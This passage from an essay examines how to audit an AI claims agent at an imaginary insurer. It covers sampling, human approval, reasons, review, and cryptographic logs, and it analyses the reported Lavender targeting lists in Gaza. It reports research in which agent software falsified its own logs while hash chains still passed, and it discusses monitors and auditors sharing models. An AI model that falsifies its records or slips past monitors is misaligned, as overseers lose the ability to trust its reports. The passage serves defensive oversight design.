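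David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that statistical evidence lacks sensitivity to the truth. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably have given different evidence, but the organiser's figures would have been practically the same. They connected this to incentives. If a court will hold all spectators liable whether or not they paid, nobody has a reason to pay at the gate, because those who do will pay twice.

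Accepting these explanations means accepting more wrong verdicts. A court that refuses the 99% evidence protects ten honest people but lets 990 gatecrashers keep their money. Someone who cares only about the number of correct verdicts should accept the statistic, and some scholars do. Courts are also not entirely consistent. The US Supreme Court refused to decide the Wal-Mart workers' claims by formula, but let Tyson's workers use an average.

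### Judging a decider

The puzzle largely disappears when an auditor uses a sample to judge the insurer's agent. The auditor wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes, so a rate answers the question. The agent's own behavior produces the errors in the sample, so the evidence is causally connected to what is in dispute. The evidence is also sensitive to the truth, because a worse agent would probably have produced a worse sample. Similarly, 501 gatecrashers are excellent evidence that the organiser's fence is too low.

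The same puzzle arises when the insurer answers a claimant's lawsuit by citing its 99.4% rate of correct refusals. That rate would hardly change if the insurer had wrongly refused this claimant. An insurer that could answer every complaint this way would also have no reason to review the claimant's file.

An auditor can also overlook the same problem in the agent's decisions. Suppose 99% of the claims from a certain repair shop are fraudulent, and the agent refuses all of them for that reason alone. An auditor who checks only whether the refusals were correct will score the agent at 99%. The one honest customer in a hundred is in the same position as the spectator who paid. To notice this, the auditor must also check what evidence the agent used about each customer.

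### The Lavender lists

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify targets for assassination in Gaza (summarised in Fortune, 2024). According to a passage reproduced by iSideWith, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying their affiliation with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war.

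One source told the reporter, Yuval Abraham, that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The army disputes this account, saying that the system's output is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully assess such reports without access to the army's systems.

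If the report is accurate, the sample gave a fairly precise estimate of the error rate. A random sample of 400 with 90% accuracy puts that rate between about 7% and 13%, so roughly 100 of every 1,000 people on the list did not belong there. The main weakness was that the sample could identify mistakes only among the 400 people checked. A 20-second check that a target is male would not find the rest, because a wrongly listed man would pass it.

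The 90% average also does not show what evidence put a particular man on the list, or whether he had only a loose connection to Hamas. Even a correct identification would not establish who else was in the building. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the average cannot show that anyone did so in his case.

The army and +972 disagree about whether the sample replaced approval of each target. If officers assessed each target, as the army says, the sample only tested a tool that helped them. If they approved names in 20 seconds because the sample had come out well, the sample's average result became the justification for each killing. A person on such a list gets no notice and can't object, and no later review can restore his life. Of the four demands, only careful approval in advance could have protected him.

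### Which demands depend on the error rate

If the insurer's agent improved until it wrongly refused only one claimant in a million, there would be much less reason to have a person approve each refusal, because the main purpose of approval is to prevent mistakes. Legislators could reasonably drop the requirement, as Congress did for automatically calculated tax penalties. But there is a strong argument that a person should make and answer for decisions that involve a moral judgment or end a life, even if software would make fewer mistakes.

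Even if only one in a million refusals were wrong, the case for giving each claimant reasons would hardly change. The wrongly refused claimant would get the same kind of letter as the other 999,999, and could discover the mistake only by reading why the insurer refused the claim.

If errors were rare, reviewers would overturn almost nothing and review on request would become cheaper, but a wrongly refused claimant would need it as much as before. A low error rate could justify a simpler form of review, such as a written reply instead of a hearing. The Supreme Court used the rate this way in Eldridge's case.

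The need for a record does not depend on the error rate either. The claimant's reviewer needs the record to find out what went wrong, and the insurer could not have established an error rate of one in a million without it.

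## Can sampling be combined with other safeguards to meet both demands?

Yes, but the combination would rely mostly on the other safeguards. The insurer could answer for each decision its AI agent makes, and track the agent's overall errors, with about eight reviewers instead of the 208 it would need to read everything. People would approve every refusal before it goes out and check a random sample of the claims the agent pays. All the insurer's numbers are illustrative because they rest on assumptions about an imaginary company.

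### Sorting the actions

The agent pays 23,000 of the month's 25,000 claims and proposes to refuse the other 2,000. The insurer records all 1,000,000 of the agent's actions and checks them with software. Some checks apply fixed rules, for example by comparing the address on a medical report with the one in the customer's file. Others use a monitor that scores how suspicious actions are.

A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each proposed refusal and looks at the surgeon's letter and the policy before seeing the agent's fraud score. Otherwise the reviewer might decide based on the score before reading either document. People also approve actions that the insurer can't undo, such as sending a medical report outside the company or making a payment above a set limit.

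Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a person can approve a defined batch of actions at once, such as several documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still check later whether the approval covered each document. Batch approval would save time when a hospital needs ten reports, but it would not work for refusals, because each claimant's case is different.

| Actions | Number a month | What people do | Staff hours |
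|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2,000 claims the agent proposes to refuse | 80,000 | Approve or reject each refusal, 15 minutes each | 500 |
| Irreversible actions in paid claims | 3,000 | Approve each in advance, 2 minutes each | 100 |
| Other actions in paid claims that the monitor flags | 3,000 | Read each, 2 minutes each | 100 |
| In a random 300 paid claims | 12,000 | Read each claim from start to finish, 80 minutes each | 400 |
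| Everything else | 902,000 | Nothing, unless an error leads to a search | 0 |

Each refusal letter gives the reasons in the claimant's own case. When 100 claimants ask for another review, someone other than the original reviewer spends 90 minutes on each file and any new evidence, or 150 hours in all. The insurer sets aside another 50 hours to search for similar cases whenever it finds an error. The total is 1,300 hours a month, or about 52,000 euros at 40 euros an hour, excluding computing and outside auditors.

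Approving refusals takes more of this time than anything else. Where the law lets the insurer automate a refusal, as British law probably does for a stolen bicycle claim, the insurer could drop the approval but would still have to give reasons and review the refusal on request.

### What remains undetected

Suppose the month's 20 harmful actions are 12 wrongful refusals, four medical reports sent to the wrong address and four mistaken changes to payment records. Reviewers who recognise 70% of wrongful refusals stop about eight of the 12. The address check and the approval stop three of the four reports. The fourth goes out because the address in the customer's file is out of date. The monitor flags three of the four payment errors, and staff recognise two of those three as mistakes.

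That leaves seven harmful actions undetected. If 208 reviewers with the same 70% sensitivity read the whole log, they would miss six. The layered design does almost as well at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. Of the 13 harmful actions it catches, it stops 11 before they affect anyone.

This result depends heavily on how often the reviewers notice wrongful refusals. If they noticed them as rarely as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, they would stop one or two of the 12. Planted test cases would measure the reviewers' detection rate.

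The random sample has only about a 4% chance of including any of the three harmful actions left in paid claims. It is mainly useful for putting an upper bound on the number of harmful claims. If staff find no harm in the 300 claims sampled, the insurer can publish a bound of about 330 among the 23,000, allowing for reviewers who miss 30% of harmful claims. A year of samples with no harm found would lower the bound to about 27 a month, provided the agent did not change.

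Searching for similar cases is the best way to reach the claimants whom reviewers failed. Suppose one of them complains, and the second reviewer finds that the agent misread a handwritten letter. Software then lists every refusal in the past year that relied on a handwritten letter, say 600. Rereading them takes 150 hours, or three months of the time set aside. At four missed refusals a month, there are 48 in a year. If half of those came from misread handwriting, the search would find about 16 people besides the one who complained.

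*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a similar search for a cause at another imaginary insurance company. Customers in some parts of town complain about high premiums, and an auditor with access to the system traces the premiums to old data from a time when many young drivers lived there. Refunding only the people who complained would have left everyone else in those areas overpaying.

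### Records that reveal tampering

Searches and reviews depend on an accurate record, and the insurer has an interest in how that record looks. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes preserving the evidence when a decision is made, using a cryptographic method called a commitment, which it compares to a sealed envelope. A program uses a file to compute a short code, the commitment, and a separate opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the code. But if the insurer later reveals the file and the key, anyone can confirm that they match the code, and the insurer can't pass off a different file as the original.

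When the agent refuses a claim, the insurer's software would make separate commitments to the rules and instructions in force, the evidence in the claim, and the outcome. It would publish the three codes or send them to a regulator. If the claimant sued two years later, the insurer would give the court the files and keys. If the insurer had since replaced the instructions with a fairer version, the new ones would not match the original code.

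Kroll and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that the committed rule, applied to the committed evidence, produces the committed outcome, without revealing any of the three. A company could still destroy its keys, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority might then assume the worst about the missing files.

These proofs suit fixed rules, such as a payment limit, much better than they suit a large language model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) say in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that ways of proving what the largest models computed are not yet ready for everyday use. The insurer can still commit to the model's version and instructions, the evidence and the answer. That fixes the insurer's account of what happened, though another run of the same model might give a different answer.

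Developers have since built many such logs for AI agents. Most use a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several of these systems and a draft internet standard for agent logs. *Mandato* (2026) records the exact permissions that applied to each action, and the design in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) lets an outsider rerun the recorded policy on any decision. A company that controls the whole chain could rebuild it from the beginning, so *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of messages and human approvals on a blockchain that the company does not run.

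A hash chain can't show whether a log entry was true when it was recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an agent falsify its own log in 28 runs. The software left out the model's reply in half of them and added an invented sentence in the rest. The hash chain passed all 28 as intact. The researchers also examined 16 widely available agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

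Their remedy is a second log, kept by a program that the agent's software does not control. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms about added or changed content in the 84 unaltered records. The insurer's existing mail and payment systems could provide a second log, because they handle every letter and every payment.

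With separate logs, the insurer can check some claims about its oversight in full. Zhao uses the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. To check whether a person approves every refusal letter, an auditor would compare the agent's log with the mail system's log and with approvals stored on a separate server. One letter without an approval would disprove the claim, as long as the approval log was complete. Confirming the claim requires every letter to match, and software can compare them all in seconds, so there is no reason to check only a sample.

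### Records and reviews

Even a perfect record of a refusal doesn't show that the refusal was correct. The record can show that the agent received the surgeon's letter, followed the current instructions and refused the claim, and every hash can match. The agent may still have misread the letter, and nobody will know until someone checks the letter itself. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about publishing a decision rule, which they call "not a substitute for individualized review".

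An approval log is similarly limited because, as Zhao notes, it can't show what the approver understood. A reviewer who approves after one second may leave the same entry as one who reads for 15 minutes. The insurer can partly address this by recording which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and Colorado's rules treat that kind of evidence as relevant. But someone can keep a document open without reading it, so the insurer would still need to plant test cases.

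People who read a log carefully can still miss what is wrong with it. Dai and colleagues had three people read each of 115 altered records, and a majority of the three noticed the alteration in only 37% of the records.

### Who draws and judges the sample

The insurer should not be able to influence which claims auditors read. Kroll and colleagues describe a way to make random choices that anyone can verify. A program computes all its choices from one starting number, called a seed, so anyone with the seed can rerun the program and get the same result. The seed combines a number the insurer committed to in advance with a number that an outside body publishes later.

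The insurer first commits to the month's complete log, then the outside body publishes its number, and then the program selects the 300 claims. The order matters because an insurer that knew the selection before the log was fixed could alter those files.

Someone also has to judge whether the selected claims contain harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

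- Who controls and pays the auditor?
- Does the auditor's AI share a model or other components with the agent?
- Could the audited company have altered the evidence?

The lowest grade counts for the whole audit, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if it used the same AI model as the insurer's agent, because it would probably misread the same handwriting. Using several models helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

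In one set of calculations, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would report only 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. An internal team with different AI and better-protected records would report 51.6%. Because these percentages come from assumed values rather than measurements, they are better evidence that shared models matter than of how much they matter. A person who reads the original letter avoids the problem of shared models.

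The insurer's staff can read the 300 claims, but an outside auditor should recheck some of their judgments. The auditor should also reread a random selection of approved refusals to check whether the stated reasons match the evidence. An office that measures its own accuracy has a reason not to find mistakes, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed.

An outside auditor may have a similar reason if the insurer chooses and pays it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The paper proposes that companies pay into a fund and that a separate administrator choose and pay the auditors. It also proposes testing auditors with simulated cases mixed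 into their ordinary work, and having an oversight body recheck some audits at random and others because of high stakes or credible complaints.

The law does not go nearly as far. California will require AI auditors to register from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job there during the audit. Legislators dropped a proposed ban on taking a job at the company within 12 months after the audit, although *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods of this kind. Another new California law, SB 813, lets the state designate qualified evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require companies to use them.

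### What a regulator needs to see

The introduction to the EU's 2024 audit regulation for the largest online platforms, published on EUR-Lex, allows auditors to use samples but says the audit report should justify the sample's size and method. Auditors could do this by stating the margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable. These rules do not apply to insurers, but a regulator could reasonably ask the insurer for the same information.

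The insurer's report for March might list the population as all 23,000 paid claims, with no exclusions, and confirm that the total matches the payment system. Exclusions are easy to overlook. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a tool that stopped reading files at its limit of about 8 megabytes, so its hashes were valid but covered only the beginning of each file. They want every important record to state which cases it covers, which it excludes and why.

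The report would then explain how the program drew 300 whole claims and publish the random seed. If reviewers found no harm, it would give the upper bound of 330 harmful claims and the 95% confidence level. It would also give the basis for the 70% sensitivity, for example that reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted cases. They might have caught that many partly by luck, and the true sensitivity might be as low as 58%, which would raise the bound to about 400 harmful claims. The regulator also needs the rate of false alarms, because reviewers could catch every planted case by flagging everything.

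If the sample did contain a harmful claim, it would represent about 77 in the whole month. The insurer should then report the cause, how it searched for similar cases, how many people it compensated, and what it changed. Without this information, the regulator would know how often the agent fails but not whether anyone had corrected the failures.

### The design and the four demands

| Demand | How the design meets it | What sampling adds | What can still go wrong |
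|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person considers every refusal before it goes out | Rereading some approved refusals tests how careful the reviewers were | Reviewers miss about four of 12 wrongful refusals |
| Reasons | Every refusal letter gives the reasons in that case | Auditors can compare some letters with the evidence | A letter may accurately describe a mistaken reading |
| Review on request | A different person reviews every refusal that a claimant contests | It can uncover faults that nobody has contested | A claimant may not ask |
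| Record | The insurer commits to every action, and separate systems log letters and payments | Reading whole claims can reveal gaps in the log | An action may bypass both logs |

Sampling alone does not meet any of the four demands, but it tests whether the safeguards that meet them are working. The German income tax system combines similar elements, though it does not generally require an official to approve each assessment.

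### Objections

Sorting the actions could arguably count as an automated decision, because software selects which files people see and a preparatory step can be the legally relevant decision, as with SCHUFA's credit score. This would be a serious problem if a suspicion score determined which refusals people reviewed. Here a person reviews every refusal whatever its score, and the monitor can only add other files for people to read.

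The objection is stronger for claims that the agent does not label as refusals. The agent might pay half of what a customer asked for, or keep requesting documents until the customer gives up. The insurer therefore has to treat partial payments and long delays as refusals. If 1,500 of the 23,000 paid claims were partial payments, having staff approve them would take another 375 hours a month, or more than two extra reviewers. The random sample can help check this rule, because staff who read paid claims from start to finish will see whether the agent is misclassifying adverse decisions.

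Another objection is that few people appeal. If the four people who receive wrongful refusals are no more likely to ask for a review than other claimants, one of them will ask about once every five months. This is a good reason not to make appeals the main safeguard, and most of the design works without them. The insurer can also make asking easier, for example by including a reply link in the letter. If requests rose from 100 to 400 a month, the insurer would need nearly three more reviewers. Even so, some people will lose money they are owed because a reviewer missed the mistake and they never objected.

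Complete records also threaten privacy. The insurer would hold a detailed log of the medical and financial affairs of thousands of people, which thieves could steal and its own staff could misuse. Separating the proof of a decision from its contents partly addresses this. *Mandato* stores commitments in place of sensitive details, so the company can reveal a detail later without keeping personal data in bulk in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets the operator permanently erase the encrypted contents of old entries while leaving the hash chain intact, so the log still shows that each decision took place and what the outcome was. Zhao recommends that the second log contain only the details needed to check a claim.

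This does not remove the conflict entirely. Once the insurer erases a surgeon's letter, it can still prove that it refused the claim, but nobody can review whether the refusal was right. The insurer therefore has to keep the letter for as long as the claimant can object or sue, which may be years, and limit who can open it.
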